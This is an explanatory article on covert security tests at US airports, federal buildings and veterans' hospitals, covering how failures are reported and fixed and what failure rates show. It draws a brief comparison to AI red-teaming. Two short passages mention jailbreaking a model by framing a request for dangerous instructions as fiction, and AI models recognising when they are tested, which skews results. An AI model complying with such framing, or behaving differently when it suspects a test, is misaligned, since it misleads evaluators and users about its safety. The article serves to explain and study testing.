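# Why covert security tests keep finding failures that are not fixed, and whether AI red-teaming has the same problem

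## What a covert test is and what should happen after one fails

A covert test is an authorised attempt to get a prohibited item or person past security while the staff on duty don't know they are being tested. The tester usually poses as a passenger or visitor and carries a gun or a mock bomb. Security agencies also use the military term "red team" for a group that plays the adversary against its own side's defences. The US government has run covert tests at airports and federal buildings for decades, and security has often done poorly. In the best-known case, in 2015, airport screeners reportedly missed the item in 67 of 70 tests.

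A failed covert test is useful if somebody then fixes the weakness it found. But the result has to pass through several offices before that happens, and it can stall in any of them. Public records describe in detail how this process should work for airport checkpoints.

### One test at an airport

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), screens passengers and their bags at about 440 US airports. It also runs covert tests on its own checkpoints. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, watched 26 of these tests at five airports. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes the procedure used at the time.

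To prepare a covert test, the testing office writes a scenario that sets out the test's purpose, the item and how the tester will carry it, such as an explosive device inside a shoe. The item may be on the tester's body, in a carry-on bag or in checked luggage. When TSA's Inspection office ran the test, specialists at headquarters built the item and concealed it the same way every time, and each tester had a background story about the purpose of the trip. Inspection wanted results that would hold for airports across the country, so it picked airports at random and ran each scenario many times. For one scenario in fiscal year 2016, its testers tried 280 times to get certain assembled explosive devices through larger airports in carry-on luggage.

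The local police and the airport's Federal Security Director, TSA's senior official there, then learn that a test is coming. The Inspection teams that GAO watched told the director just before they started, which left little time for a warning to reach the checkpoint.

The tester joins the queue like anyone else. An officer checks the boarding pass and identity document, the tester walks through a metal detector or a body scanner, and the bag goes through an X-ray machine. If a machine raises an alarm, the screeners should follow it up, perhaps with a pat-down or a swab for traces of explosive. The screeners pass the test if they recognise the item and keep it from getting past the checkpoint. Inspection's teams ran their tests at two checkpoints at the same time and left the airport after a single round. Inspection's managers told GAO that once the staff at one checkpoint know about a test,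 there is no reliable way to stop the news from spreading to the others.

After a test, the testers meet with the screeners and their supervisors to review what the screeners did well, explain the correct procedure for anything they missed, and collect details about what led to the result. TSA's other testing office, Security Operations, also had its testers log every failure in a database. They recorded the task that went wrong, such as reading the X-ray image, the step within that task, and one of three causes: the screener did not know the procedure, carried it out badly, or gave it too little importance.

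The results go to TSA's managers at the airport, who have to schedule retraining. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, a screener who fails an operational test may not perform that screening function until completing remedial training. The ban covers only that function, so as the statute is worded, someone who missed a gun on the X-ray screen could still check boarding passes the same afternoon. A 2018 amendment also required TSA to set up recurring training for screeners. This includes training on false travel documents and emerging threats, in response to weaknesses that covert tests identify.

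Retraining deals with the people who failed. Retraining one shift in one city changes very little if the scanner cannot detect the item or if every airport follows the same faulty procedure. A weakness that a test reveals and someone reports is called a finding, and this kind has to go to people with more power than an airport manager.

### Who tests, and who can order a repair

Two TSA offices ran covert tests. Inspection tested the whole system, including the machines and the written procedures, while Security Operations tested only whether screeners followed the existing procedures. In July 2018 TSA began to move the Security Operations programme under Inspection, and it was still doing so when GAO finished its audit.

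The DHS inspector general is an independent auditor outside TSA but within the same department, and sends its own undercover staff through TSA's checkpoints. John Roth, then the inspector general, told a Senate committee in 2015 that his office had carried out eight covert-testing audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004 (Roth, 2015, *Oversight of the Transportation Security Administration*). GAO is outside the department. It can audit how an agency tests itself, as it did in 2019, and it can also send in its own testers.

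Federal buildings have a separate guard force, the Federal Protective Service (FPS), which is also part of DHS and relies mainly on contract guards. FPS tests those guards covertly, and GAO has done so too. Because the guards work for private companies, FPS has to fix the problem partly through a contract when one of them misses a weapon.

The inspector general and GAO can only recommend fixes, and the agency may reject them. TSA accepted all nine recommendations that GAO made in 2019. It had earlier rejected most of the inspector general's 17 recommendations on PreCheck, the programme that gives lighter screening to travellers whom TSA considers low-risk. Those came from an ordinary inspection rather than covert tests, but TSA is free to reject either kind. As inspector general, Roth could do little more than criticize the refusal, and he told the senators that it showed a failure to understand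 how grave the situation was.

TSA's own testers had little more power to get failures fixed. Inspection officials told GAO that before 2015 they had no authority to make other offices share the resources needed for a repair. That year, TSA created an internal process to secure those offices' cooperation. The power to order a repair rests with the head of TSA and, above them, the secretary of homeland security. Congress can overrule both by passing a law, and it did so for retraining. As a result, the most clearly compulsory repair after a failed test is retraining the individual screener.

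### From finding to closure

A finding about the system as a whole requires more steps. It should go through seven before anyone can fairly call it fixed.

| Step | What should happen | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The testers describe the weakness and recommend changes, often in a classified document | Inspector general, GAO or TSA's testers |
| Recipient | The report reaches officials who can do something about it | Auditors and the department's leadership |
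| Management decision | The agency states formally whether it agrees and what it will do | The audited agency |
| Owner | One office, the vulnerability owner, takes responsibility for the repair | The agency's leadership |
| Repair | The owner changes the training, the procedure or the equipment | The vulnerability owner |
| Retest | Testers try again to see whether the weakness has gone | Any of the testing bodies |
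| Closure | Somebody formally marks the finding as dealt with | The auditor or, for internal findings, the agency |

DHS and its agencies have 90 days after an inspector general's report to issue a management decision. CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, a March 2026 account of one stalled audit, attributes this limit to federal law and DHS policy. The reply should come with a plan for corrective action, according to CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report*. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, has a separate limit of six months for resolving a recommendation. DHS OIG's *DHS Open Unresolved Recommendations More Than Six Months Old* (2020), a list from the department's Office of Inspector General, cites that limit.

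Neither date is enforced automatically. OMB's *Revised Circular A-50* (2024), which replaced rules from 1982, makes agency managers and auditors share responsibility for follow-up. In practice the split is uneven, because auditors can keep asking for a decision but only the agency can make one. When TSA missed the 90-day deadline on the audit that CBS News described, the inspector general wrote letters. According to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026), Senator Tammy Duckworth then wrote a letter arguing that TSA's failure to respond violated federal law, OMB guidance and the department's own directives.

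DHS OIG counts a recommendation as "open unresolved" until the department submits a corrective action plan and the auditors accept it. A "resolved" recommendation therefore has an agreed plan, but the checkpoint may still work exactly as it did on the day of the test. At the end of March 2020, 18 recommendations to DHS had been unresolved for more than six months. Two of them came from covert tests at airports. The older one, from a September 2017 audit of checkpoint screening, had been unresolved for 918 days by the office's count. Both are classified, so the public can see that they were unresolved but cannot read them.

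A later edition of the list, DHS OIG's *Open Unresolved Recommendations Older Than 6 Months*, from September 2022, gives a reason for each entry: the department disagreed and kept to its position, it did not send an adequate plan in time, or the two sides dispute the evidence or the proposed remedy. A long delay therefore doesn't always mean neglect, because the department may have read the report and concluded that the auditors were wrong.

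Closure is a stricter test than resolution, but it doesn't necessarily show that the problem is fixed. DHS OIG closes a recommendation once the department has completed the agreed actions and the auditors have verified that it did so. It may also close one at the request of a designated DHS official, or because of special circumstances. If the department promised new training and every screener took the course, the auditors can close the recommendation without sending another tester through the checkpoint. TSA's internal process leaves a similar gap. GAO notes that Inspection may, in some cases, run a follow-up covert test after closure. That retest is the most direct evidence that a repair works, but it is optional.

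### Four meanings of "not fixed"

When an agency fails a new round of tests, critics tend to complain that it never fixed the problem. That complaint can describe four situations, which look much the same from outside but each require different evidence to establish.

The inspector general issued his final classified report on checkpoint tests on 1 November 2025. Nearly five months later, TSA had still not said whether it agreed with the findings, CBS News reported. Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, had testified that the department had implemented all the recommendations, but the inspector general answered that his office had received no evidence of this. Correspondence is usually enough to show that an agency has not acted, although a missing reply does not quite prove that nothing changed at the checkpoint.

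TSA tried to fix its screening of checked baggage, but the fix did not work. It told the inspector general that since 2009 it had spent $540 million on equipment for screening checked baggage and another $11 million on training. Roth testified that a new round of covert tests, which the inspector general's office reported in September 2014, showed no improvement on the office's 2009 report. Invoices and attendance sheets would have shown that TSA had acted, but only a comparison of tests before and after the spending could show that detection had not improved.

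A repair can work and then decay. After retraining, screeners might do thorough pat-downs for a few months, then hurry again as queues grow. A retest in the first week would find the weakness gone, but a retest a year later would find it back. To tell decay from a repair that never worked, testers need at least one good result between the two failures. Protection can also disappear because somebody withdraws it. US airports began requiring passengers to take off their shoes in 2006, after a man tried to set off explosives in his footwear on a flight in 2001. DHS dropped the rule in July 2025, and covert tests after the change raised serious concerns about it, according to CBS News's sources. The rule was a response to an attack rather than a test finding, so this case is similar to the decay of a repair but not an example of it.

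The agency fixed the case that the testers tried, but similar cases still get through. Suppose screeners miss a mock bomb in a laptop, study X-ray images of laptops, and find the next one. They might still miss the same device in another appliance. Actual fixes can be just as narrow. When screeners had trouble with a scenario that involved colorimetric testing, a chemical check on powders and other granular material, Security Operations wrote a pamphlet to clarify the procedure, its officials told GAO. The pamphlet may well have solved the problem, and a retest with the same scenario could confirm that. But testers would have to change the scenario to learn how screeners handle a threat that the pamphlet doesn't mention.

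### The same idea applied to AI

AI red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave in ways its developer forbids, to find weaknesses. For example, a tester might present a request for dangerous instructions as a scene in a novel and see whether the model complies. The main difference from an airport test is how easily a test can be repeated. Each of TSA's tests needed a person, a prop and a checkpoint whose officers did not expect a test, and Inspection discarded results from any officer who had faced the same item before. A tester can repeat an attempt on a model thousands of times at little cost, with or without small changes, and can therefore find failures too rare to show up in an airport programme. If an attack succeeds once in a thousand independent tries, 280 tests, the size of Inspection's 2016 exercise, would find it about one time in four, and 5,000 would find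 it more than 99 times in 100.

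## What the tests have found at airports, federal buildings and hospitals

In every round of covert tests with a public result, the testers got past security about half the time or more. The evidence is uneven. For federal buildings and veterans' hospitals, GAO has published counts and described how it ran its tests. TSA classifies the airport results, so the two best-known failure rates there, from 2015 and 2017, come from unnamed people who spoke to ABC News.

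### Airports before 2015

The DHS inspector general's eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening began in 2004. In May 2015, Roth told a House committee that his office's auditors had tried to carry simulated explosives and weapons through checkpoints and had looked for other ways into secured areas (The Washington Times, 2015).

The classification covers the test results, any trend or comparison based on them, and the specific weaknesses. The public usually gets a title, a date and a few sentences. *TSA* (Roth, 2015), a statement to the House oversight committee that November, is one of the fuller public accounts of the early rounds. The oldest round Roth mentioned was an audit of checked baggage that his office reported in 2009.

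In November 2011 the office reported on covert tests of body scanners, which TSA calls advanced imaging technology. The machines were an earlier generation than those in use by 2015. Roth said these tests were "far broader" than the 2015 round and also found significant vulnerabilities, but he gave no failure rate.

The next report, in January 2012, covered access to the secure areas of airports rather than screening. Auditors tried various ways to get in and found weaknesses that could have let unescorted people without clearance reach aircraft and checked bags. Those results are also classified, and Roth would say only that they were disappointing, like the rest.

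The 2014 audit of checked baggage found no improvement since 2009 and attributed the failures to both staff and machines. It also found that TSA had no process for working out why a machine had missed an item in a test, and could not independently check whether its explosive detection machines were working to the correct standard. If a bag with a mock bomb went through unnoticed, TSA might not have known whether to retrain the operator or call the manufacturer.

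TSA's own testers were also getting through, although the public knows of this mainly from isolated cases. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, an ABC News story (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), described a 2013 case in which an undercover investigator with a fake bomb hidden on his body got through a metal detector and a pat-down at Newark airport. TSA said at the time that its red team ran tests every week and often made them as difficult as possible. John Pistole, then head of the agency, told a House hearing that the testers were "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the protocols were. That was a reasonable defence for failures against TSA's own red team, but it would be a poor one for failures in the tests that made headlines two years later.

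### The 2015 result

The most famous figure in the field comes from Fishel and colleagues, who reported on 1 June 2015 that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests, or 96 percent. Their sources were officials who knew the results from a briefing on a recent inspector general's report. The testers carried mock explosives or banned weapons. In one test, a metal detector went off and a screener patted the tester down but missed the fake explosive device taped to his back. The officials said the testing had ended recently but would not give dates.

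In a written statement, DHS neither confirmed nor disputed the number. It said that Jeh Johnson, then secretary of homeland security, had ordered TSA to take a series of actions as soon as he learned of the initial findings. Officials also pointed out that airports have other layers of security, such as bomb-sniffing dogs.

Roth's office finished its report that September. In public he described the tests without giving a rate. Auditors had run multiple tests at eight airports of different sizes, including some of the largest and some with private screeners instead of TSA's. The results were the same everywhere. He called them "disappointing and troubling" and attributed the failures to technology, procedures and human error. He also said the auditors had found whole layers of security missing.

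Because the leak came in June and the report in September, some newspapers treated them as two separate failures. The Washington Times placed the September findings after the June disclosure. *Watchdog slams TSA* (Kasperowicz, 2015) said that TSA had "once again failed" and dated the latest round of testing to September. A reader of either article could easily conclude that TSA had failed in the spring, been warned, and failed again by autumn.

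The two accounts almost certainly describe the same round of tests. The best evidence is the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Reform and Improvement* (2016), the printed record of a hearing on 8 October 2015 at which Roth was a witness. Kathleen Rice, the senior Democrat on the transportation security subcommittee, said that the results of Roth's latest classified report had leaked to the media in June, before the report was complete, and gave the figure as 67 of 70. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the full committee, gave the report's title and also said that details of it had leaked that summer. He added that Roth had since briefed the subcommittee on the final version.

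The order of events also fits. Roth said that Johnson summoned TSA's leaders within 24 hours of receiving preliminary results, and ABC News had already reported Johnson's reaction on 1 June.

ABC News reported security failures at dozens of airports and called the testers "Red Teams". Roth said that the tests covered eight airports and that the testers were ordinary auditors with no special knowledge or training. His account is more reliable on both points because his own office ran the tests. Since the testers were ordinary auditors, nobody could blame the failures on testers with the expertise that Pistole had described.

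A smaller problem is that the dates conflict. *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016), a statement to a Senate committee, placed the tests in "last summer", but the officials ABC cited had said before 1 June that the testing was over. Roth may have been thinking of the months when his office wrote the report. If some of the testing took place after the leak, the final count is not 67 of 70.

The number is therefore a preliminary figure from unnamed officials, and the final one remains classified. Members of Congress hedged when they repeated it after their briefing. Rice said that "it was reported", and the subcommittee's chairman, John Katko, said that screening was "allegedly" wrong 96 percent of the time. Roth did not confirm it in his statements that autumn or the following June.

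He did give one reason to believe that the true rate was high. TSA's internal covert tests had already shown similar results. He told the House subcommittee that the result had surprised neither his office nor TSA, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

According to the 2016 statement, the auditors wanted this round to evaluate the screeners together with Automated Target Recognition, software in the body scanners. Older scanners produced an image of the passenger's body. The software replaces that image with an outline that is the same for everyone and marks the places where it has detected a possible threat. A screener then has to find out what is there. An item can get through because the software fails to mark it or because the screener fails to find what the software has marked, and a single failure rate doesn't separate the two.

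### The 2017 round

Roth's office scheduled another round of tests for the summer of 2016 and was still working out the protocols that June. The next airport result made public came in 2017, again through ABC News. The inspector general had found vulnerabilities in the screeners' performance, the equipment and the procedures, according to International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*, which relied on ABC's reporting. The inspector general's report is classified, but it is probably the September 2017 audit of checkpoint screening that produced the recommendation still unresolved 918 days later.

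A source told ABC News that the failure rate was about 80 percent. This figure is weaker than the one from 2015, which was reported with the number of tests. The 80 percent is rounded, and the account does not give the number of tests, the number of airports or the items that the testers carried. The inspector general's final report on the 2025 tests, which involved passengers who kept their shoes on, is also classified.

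### Federal buildings

The public record is much better for federal buildings. The Federal Protective Service (FPS) protects about 9,000 of them and has contract guards at roughly 2,500. The guards are responsible for checking identification, running the X-ray machines and metal detectors, and keeping prohibited items out.

In May 2009 GAO's investigators hid bomb components on their bodies and tried to get past the guards at 10 large federal buildings in four cities. Each building had more than 450 employees and many visitors. The investigators succeeded every time, according to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2010). They had planned more tests but stopped because the 100 percent failure rate was already enough to show the problem.

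In response, FPS began its own covert testing that year. From July 2009 until GAO reported in April 2010, FPS ran 53 tests in the six regions that GAO visited, using items such as guns and knives. Guards missed the item in 35 of the tests, or 66 percent.

GAO staff went along on two of these visits. In August 2009 an FPS agent put a bag containing a fake gun and a knife on an X-ray machine's belt. The guard did not recognise either one, and the agent collected his bag and walked on to the check-in desk. Another officer then tried to enter with a knife hidden on his body. The metal detector and the guard's hand-held wand both went off, but the guard could not find the knife and let him in. Only 2 of the 11 guards at that building had received the required training on X-ray machines and metal detectors.

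At a second building, in November, a guard missed a fake bomb on the X-ray screen. In the next test, a guard spotted a fake gun, and the guards detained the inspector carrying it. They told him to stand in a corner but didn't handcuff or search him, although the rules required both. While they were all watching him, a second inspector walked through the checkpoint with two knives. If only detections were counted, the gun would still be recorded as a success.

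FPS's own database held 529 records of covert tests from fiscal years 2020 to 2023. For *Federal Protective Service* (2025), GAO excluded 41 of them because the written account did not describe a test with a prohibited item, did not support the recorded outcome, or had too little detail to show that a test had taken place. In the remaining 488 tests, the guards missed the item about half the time.

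GAO considered those records reliable enough to count tests and outcomes, but not to determine which items the testers had carried. FPS staff had recorded similar outcomes of similar tests sometimes as a "pass" and sometimes as a "fail", and scenario labels did not always match the descriptions of what happened. An outsider therefore can't tell from the published figure whether guards miss bombs more often than knives.

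The guards also found more than 750,000 prohibited items on real visitors during those four years. But nobody counted the items the guards missed, so the total can't be turned into a detection rate.

GAO ran its own tests again in early 2024. Its investigators made 27 attempts at 14 buildings, all with offices that the public visits, such as Social Security or tax offices. Each time, they carried either a police baton, pepper spray, or a multi-purpose tool with a knife in a backpack, among ordinary things like loose clothing, an umbrella and a notepad. The guards found the item in 14 tests and missed it in 13.

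Eleven of the 14 buildings were in the government's two highest risk categories, and GAO tested each of those more than once. It picked the buildings to cover different regions, sizes and guard companies, so the result can't be generalized to all federal buildings. The items were also fairly mild. Pepper spray and some knives are legal to carry in many places, and missing them is less dangerous than missing a bomb.

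GAO reported the same result for these 27 tests in two ways. *Federal Facility Security* (Marroni, 2024), its July 2024 testimony to a House subcommittee, reported 13 failures, while the final report in March 2025 counted 14 detections. The testimony also said that FPS's own test results were consistent with GAO's, but gave no figure because FPS had declared the specifics of its tests law-enforcement sensitive. Eight months later, GAO was able to publish FPS's failure rate, which was about half. There has been no equivalent publication of airport results, and the public has had to depend on leaks.

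### Veterans' hospitals

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs more than 1,300 medical facilities. It has its own armed police force of more than 4,300 officers, specialists and investigators, plus about 800 contract guards. In 2025, GAO's investigators visited 30 of these facilities unannounced. The sample included medical centres and small clinics, both urban and rural, in 6 of VA's 18 regions. GAO's *Facility Security* (2026) reports three kinds of test.

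In the first, an investigator walked in with a multi-purpose tool in a backpack. Its knife blade was longer than the 2.5 inches that the law allows in federal facilities. Staff did not detect the knife at any of the 30 sites.

The guards at federal buildings in 2009 also missed every item, but the result at the hospitals is easier to explain because it mostly reflects a decision to run hospitals as open buildings. Twenty-eight of the 30 facilities had no metal detector, and neither VA's policy nor the government's security standard requires one. Without a detector, staff could probably have found a knife inside a closed backpack only by searching bags by hand.

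Some of VA's managers defend that decision. Managers at one medical centre told GAO that metal detectors would slow people down at the entrance and need extra staff, and managers at another said the machines would spoil the welcoming atmosphere. A third centre had recently started using a weapon detection system, after staff raised safety concerns and there was a suicide involving a gun at the hospital. VA police recorded 5,266 weapons offences in fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and one health care provider told GAO that a patient had brought in a machete and used it as a threat.

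The failures at the two sites that had metal detectors are harder to excuse. At one, the detector was not in use. At the other, it sounded an alarm when the investigator came through, but nobody questioned or searched him.

For the second test, an investigator sat in a waiting room and drank from a bottle labelled as vodka for at least five minutes. VA generally prohibits alcohol in its facilities. Nobody confronted the investigator in 25 of 26 tests. Police or guards were nearby in eight tests and failed to notice or act, and other staff were nearby in five. In nine tests, the investigators saw no security personnel.

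Lack of equipment can't be the reason, because staff didn't need a machine to catch this. A shortage of people may be part of it, since 19.5 percent of VA's police positions were vacant in May 2025. The test shows only that staff did not intervene, so some may also have seen the bottle and decided to leave the person alone. VA officials told GAO that they consider liquor violations less serious than drug offences, and the crime figures reflect this, with VA police recording 407 liquor violations in two years against 6,044 drug offences.

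In the third test, investigators tried to enter areas closed to the public at 16 of the 30 facilities. At eight, they got into areas that included staff offices, storage areas, treatment rooms and a laboratory for drawing blood. Locked doors kept them out at five. At two, staff stopped and questioned them after they had entered. The investigators tried whatever opportunities they saw on the day, so this test was less uniform than the other two.

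VA did not contest the results when the report came out. Its press secretary, Quinn Slaven, told Government Executive (*VA security personnel aren't detecting knives or booze*) that the department was working to raise police pay and had put its police under a single office. He disputed GAO's statement that VA had sent no comments on the draft. A GAO spokesperson replied that VA had sent a message agreeing with the recommendations, but only after the report had gone to the senator who requested it.

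### Which results can be compared

The table lists the main results by date. It omits the airport audits of 2009, 2011, 2012 and 2014 because no failure rate from them is public.

| When | Tester | Place | What the testers did | Result | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | GAO | 10 federal buildings | Carried bomb components on the body | Missed every time | GAO |
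| July 2009 to early 2010 | FPS | Federal buildings in six regions | Carried items such as guns and knives | 35 of 53 missed (66%) | GAO |
| 2015 | DHS inspector general | Eight airports | Carried mock explosives and weapons | 67 of 70 missed (96%) | Unnamed officials, through Fishel and colleagues |
| Reported 2017 | DHS inspector general | Airports, number not public | Not public | About 80% missed | Unnamed source, through International Airport Review |
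| Fiscal years 2020 to 2023 | FPS | Federal buildings | Carried various items, poorly recorded | About half of 488 missed | GAO |
| Early 2024 | GAO | 14 federal buildings | Carried a baton, pepper spray or a knife tool in a backpack | 13 of 27 missed (48%) | GAO |
| 2025 | GAO | 30 VA medical facilities | Carried a knife tool in a backpack | 30 of 30 missed | GAO |
| 2025 | GAO | VA medical facilities | Drank from a vodka bottle in a waiting room | No response in 25 of 26 | GAO |
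| 2025 | GAO | 16 VA medical facilities | Tried to enter nonpublic areas | Got in at 8 of 16 | GAO |

The miss rate in the airport rows falls from 96 percent to about 80 percent, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that screening improved. Both numbers came from anonymous sources, and the inspector general's office was writing new protocols after the 2015 round, so the later testers may have carried different items or hidden them differently. The 2011 body-scanner tests aren't comparable either, because they were broader and involved older machines.

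The two audits of checked baggage allow a better comparison. They covered the same kind of screening five years apart, and the inspector general's office, which could see both sets of classified results, concluded that nothing had improved. Outsiders cannot check whether the tests were similar enough to compare.

FPS's own tests come closest to a published series. The same agency tested the same kind of guard, and the share of items the guards found rose from about a third in 2009 and 2010 to about half between 2020 and 2023. The guards may have improved, but the early tests covered only six of FPS's 11 regions, and the later records do not reliably show what the testers carried. If the later testers carried items that were easier to find, the rate would have risen without any change in the guards. Since 2022 all regions have drawn their test items from a standard kit, which should make results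 from that year onward easier to compare if FPS also fixes its record-keeping.

Guards at federal buildings caught nothing in GAO's 2009 tests and 14 of 27 items in its 2024 tests. This doesn't show that guards improved, because the 2009 testers hid bomb parts under their clothing, while the 2024 testers carried a baton or a knife in a bag. The 2024 results are more useful as a check on the Federal Protective Service's own tests, which were done within a few years of GAO's and also found that guards missed about half of the items.

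Only one round of covert tests at VA hospitals has been published, so there is no trend to report. The closest comparison is with the federal buildings, where GAO's investigators also carried a backpack containing a multi-purpose tool with a knife. Guards who screened visitors there found about half of all the test items, while the hospitals, most of which did no such screening, found none. GAO did not publish the federal-building results for each item, so outsiders cannot compare detection rates for the knife alone.

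## What a failure rate shows and what it does not

The published failure rates come from rounds of 10 to 488 tests, and in a small round, chance can change the rate a lot. The testers' choice of scenario can also make security look worse than it usually is, and it can look better than usual if staff hear about a test in advance.

### How much could be luck

Even if screeners had a fixed chance of missing an item, two rounds of 70 tests would give slightly different counts of misses, just as two runs of 70 coin tosses would give slightly different counts of heads. A confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. If testers repeated a properly random round many times and calculated a 95 percent interval after each one, at least 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true rate.

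The exact method uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when every test has the same chance of failure. For 67 misses in 70 tests, the lower end of the interval is 88.0 percent, the true rate at which only 2.5 percent of rounds would produce 67 or more misses. The upper end is 99.1 percent, the rate at which only 2.5 percent of rounds would produce 67 or fewer. For the 13 misses in GAO's 27 tests of 2024, the same calculation gives 28.7 to 68.1 percent. That result could come from guards who miss three items in ten or from guards who miss two in three.

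| Round | Misses | Failure rate | Exact 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal buildings, GAO, 2009 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 69 to 100% |
| Federal buildings, FPS, 2009 to 2010 | 35 of 53 | 66% | 52 to 78% |
| Airports, inspector general, 2015 | 67 of 70 | 96% | 88 to 99% |
| Federal buildings, GAO, 2024 | 13 of 27 | 48% | 29 to 68% |
| Veterans' hospitals, knife test, 2025 | 30 of 30 | 100% | 88 to 100% |

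The source for the airport tests reported in 2017 gave a failure rate of about 80 percent but not the number of tests, so nobody can calculate a confidence interval. If the testers got through 16 times in 20, the interval would run from 56 to 94 percent and overlap the one for 2015. If they got through 160 times in 200, it would run from 74 to 85 percent, and chance would be unlikely to explain the difference between the two rounds.

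These intervals assume that the tests are a random sample of the screening they are meant to represent, but no round in the table used random sampling. The inspector general's auditors went to eight airports of different sizes, and GAO picked its 14 buildings in 2024 for variety. If those airports or buildings were unusual, the true national rate could lie well outside the interval. GAO also stopped its 2009 tests early because every one had failed, and the formula does not account for stopping based on the results.

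The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Tests at one checkpoint share the same machines, supervisors and habits, so 70 tests at eight airports provide less information than single tests at 70 airports would. This probably mattered less than usual in 2015. If the leaked count covers all eight airports, screeners caught only three items, so screeners at five or more of the airports caught nothing. That fits Roth's statement that the results were consistent everywhere, and it is stronger evidence than the interval that the problem was not limited to a few bad checkpoints.

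TSA's Inspection office produces better estimates of the failure rate, partly because it picks airports at random. GAO found that since the office redesigned its tests in 2016, its statisticians have calculated how many airports each scenario needs. They must set the criteria for excluding results before testing begins, so that nobody can drop inconvenient ones later, and report a confidence interval with every detection rate. With 280 tests, the number in Inspection's 2016 exercise, a failure rate of 50 percent would have an interval of roughly 44 to 56 percent. TSA classifies the actual rates, so the public can't see the best-designed estimates.

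### Who chooses the scenario

Choosing airports at random does not determine what the testers carry or where they hide it. TSA says its covert tests are mainly meant to identify vulnerabilities in the security system (Biesecker, *TSA Explains Its Covert Testing Program*). Testers with that job should go where the defences look weak. They will find more problems that way, so their failure rate will be higher than it would be for a typical item in a typical bag.

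Security Operations, the TSA office that tested only whether screeners followed procedures, chose its scenarios largely by professional judgment. Its officials told GAO that they looked for procedures that screeners often overlooked or did badly, such as pat-downs. They also reviewed earlier results for steps with low detection rates, which they thought needed more testing. They tested other procedures too, because they wanted to cover the whole range. Even so, adding tests where screeners do badly will produce a higher failure rate than testing every procedure equally.

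Suppose, as an invented example, that screeners detect 90 percent of guns in bags and 20 percent of mock bombs on the body. If half the tests use guns and half use mock bombs, the overall detection rate is 55 percent. If 80 percent use mock bombs, the rate falls to 34 percent, even though the screeners are just as good at finding each item.

The rate also depends on which passengers the testers imitate. When Security Operations compared its testing teams, it left out tests with enhanced screening, the closer inspection that TSA gives to high-risk passengers. Screeners tend to find more items in those tests because they search more thoroughly.

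A covert failure rate is therefore closer to the chance that a well-informed attacker would get through than to the chance that an ordinary person carrying a prohibited item would. A red team knows the procedures and can aim for the weakest part of the checkpoint. A criminal with a gun in his luggage may not know which part that is, and a traveller who has forgotten he is carrying a pocketknife hasn't tried to hide it.

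Roth's auditors are a partial exception, because they were not experts. Roth said that they tested checkpoint operations as a whole system under real-world conditions, and that playing down the rigour of their work would be misleading. Their scenarios still weren't typical, because their office had designed this round of tests to examine the body scanners' software as well as the screeners.

Roth also said that the tests accurately reflected the effectiveness of "the totality of aviation security", which is harder to accept. An attacker may also have to get past intelligence agencies, watch lists and a plane full of passengers, so a 96 percent failure rate at the checkpoint does not mean that an attack has a 96 percent chance of success. Roth replied that intelligence often misses the people who matter, and that 17 of the 19 hijackers on September 11 were unknown to the intelligence community.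 The checkpoint result is a much better guide to the danger from attackers like these.

Testers can also leave out the attacks that most worry their own agency. TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 scenarios in which attackers used dedicated PreCheck lanes. GAO found that only one of the 30 scenarios Security Operations planned for fiscal year 2017 tested such a lane. A high overall detection rate that year would therefore have shown little about the security of PreCheck lanes.

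GAO told a House committee in June 2019 that TSA had begun that April to match the number of tests for each scenario to the assessed likelihood of such an attack. That should make the overall failure rate more relevant to real threats. But the rate can also change when the intelligence changes, because the testers run a different mix of tests.

Inspection instead uses current intelligence on threats to aviation to choose its scenarios, and each scenario must be an attack that would kill people if it were real. Its officials told GAO they would generally not spend their limited resources on a weakness they already know well.

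Moving on to new weaknesses is a sensible way to find problems, but it makes the failure rate a poor measure of whether TSA fixes them. If testers find a hole, TSA closes it, and the testers then find another, the failure rate could stay high for years even though TSA fixed everything it was shown. The rates could be the same if TSA ignored every finding. Two high rates in a row therefore do not show that the same weakness stayed open, and if the testers never retest it, nobody learns whether it was closed.

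Inspection did this, but nothing in the public record shows that the inspector general's office did. That office's repeat audit of checked baggage is much better evidence that a fix failed than two unrelated failure rates would be.

National tests had focused on some airports more than others for years before the redesign. In 2008 GAO reported that Inspection chose airports according to the likelihood of a terrorist attack. Later red-team tests also varied between airports. GAO noted in 2016 that two airports might receive the same number of tests but entirely different kinds, which made their performance difficult to compare.

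### When the staff know about the test

A leaked test causes the opposite error, because screeners who expect a tester look harder. The detection rate rises without any change in their normal work. Some AI models can also recognise that they are probably being tested, which creates a similar problem for their developers.

Bogdan Dzakovic, a whistleblower, was a red team leader in 1999 at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversaw airport security before TSA existed. In *The Paul Revere Forum*, an event for national security whistleblowers, he described tests that year of CTX bomb-detection machines, which cost about a million dollars each. He said the results were so poor that his boss ordered the team to notify local FAA managers several days before testing an airport. On his next two trips, detection was 100 percent. He then stopped giving notice, and the results returned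 to their usual low level.

This account comes from Dzakovic's testimony, and he was publicly accusing the FAA of negligence when he gave it. He did not say how many tests the two trips involved. Better machines or training could explain why detection rose, but not why the rise disappeared as soon as the warnings stopped. If his account is right, the equipment could find the mock bombs, and the usual failures came from how people operated it. It is also possible that the managers put their best operators on duty or told them what to look for.

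TSA had a less extreme version of the same problem. From 2007 to 2016, its Aviation Screening Assessment Program measured screeners nationwide with tests that local TSA staff organised at their own airports. The program ran roughly 6,500 tests a year. TSA headquarters became suspicious because some airports reported much higher detection rates than others on the same tests.

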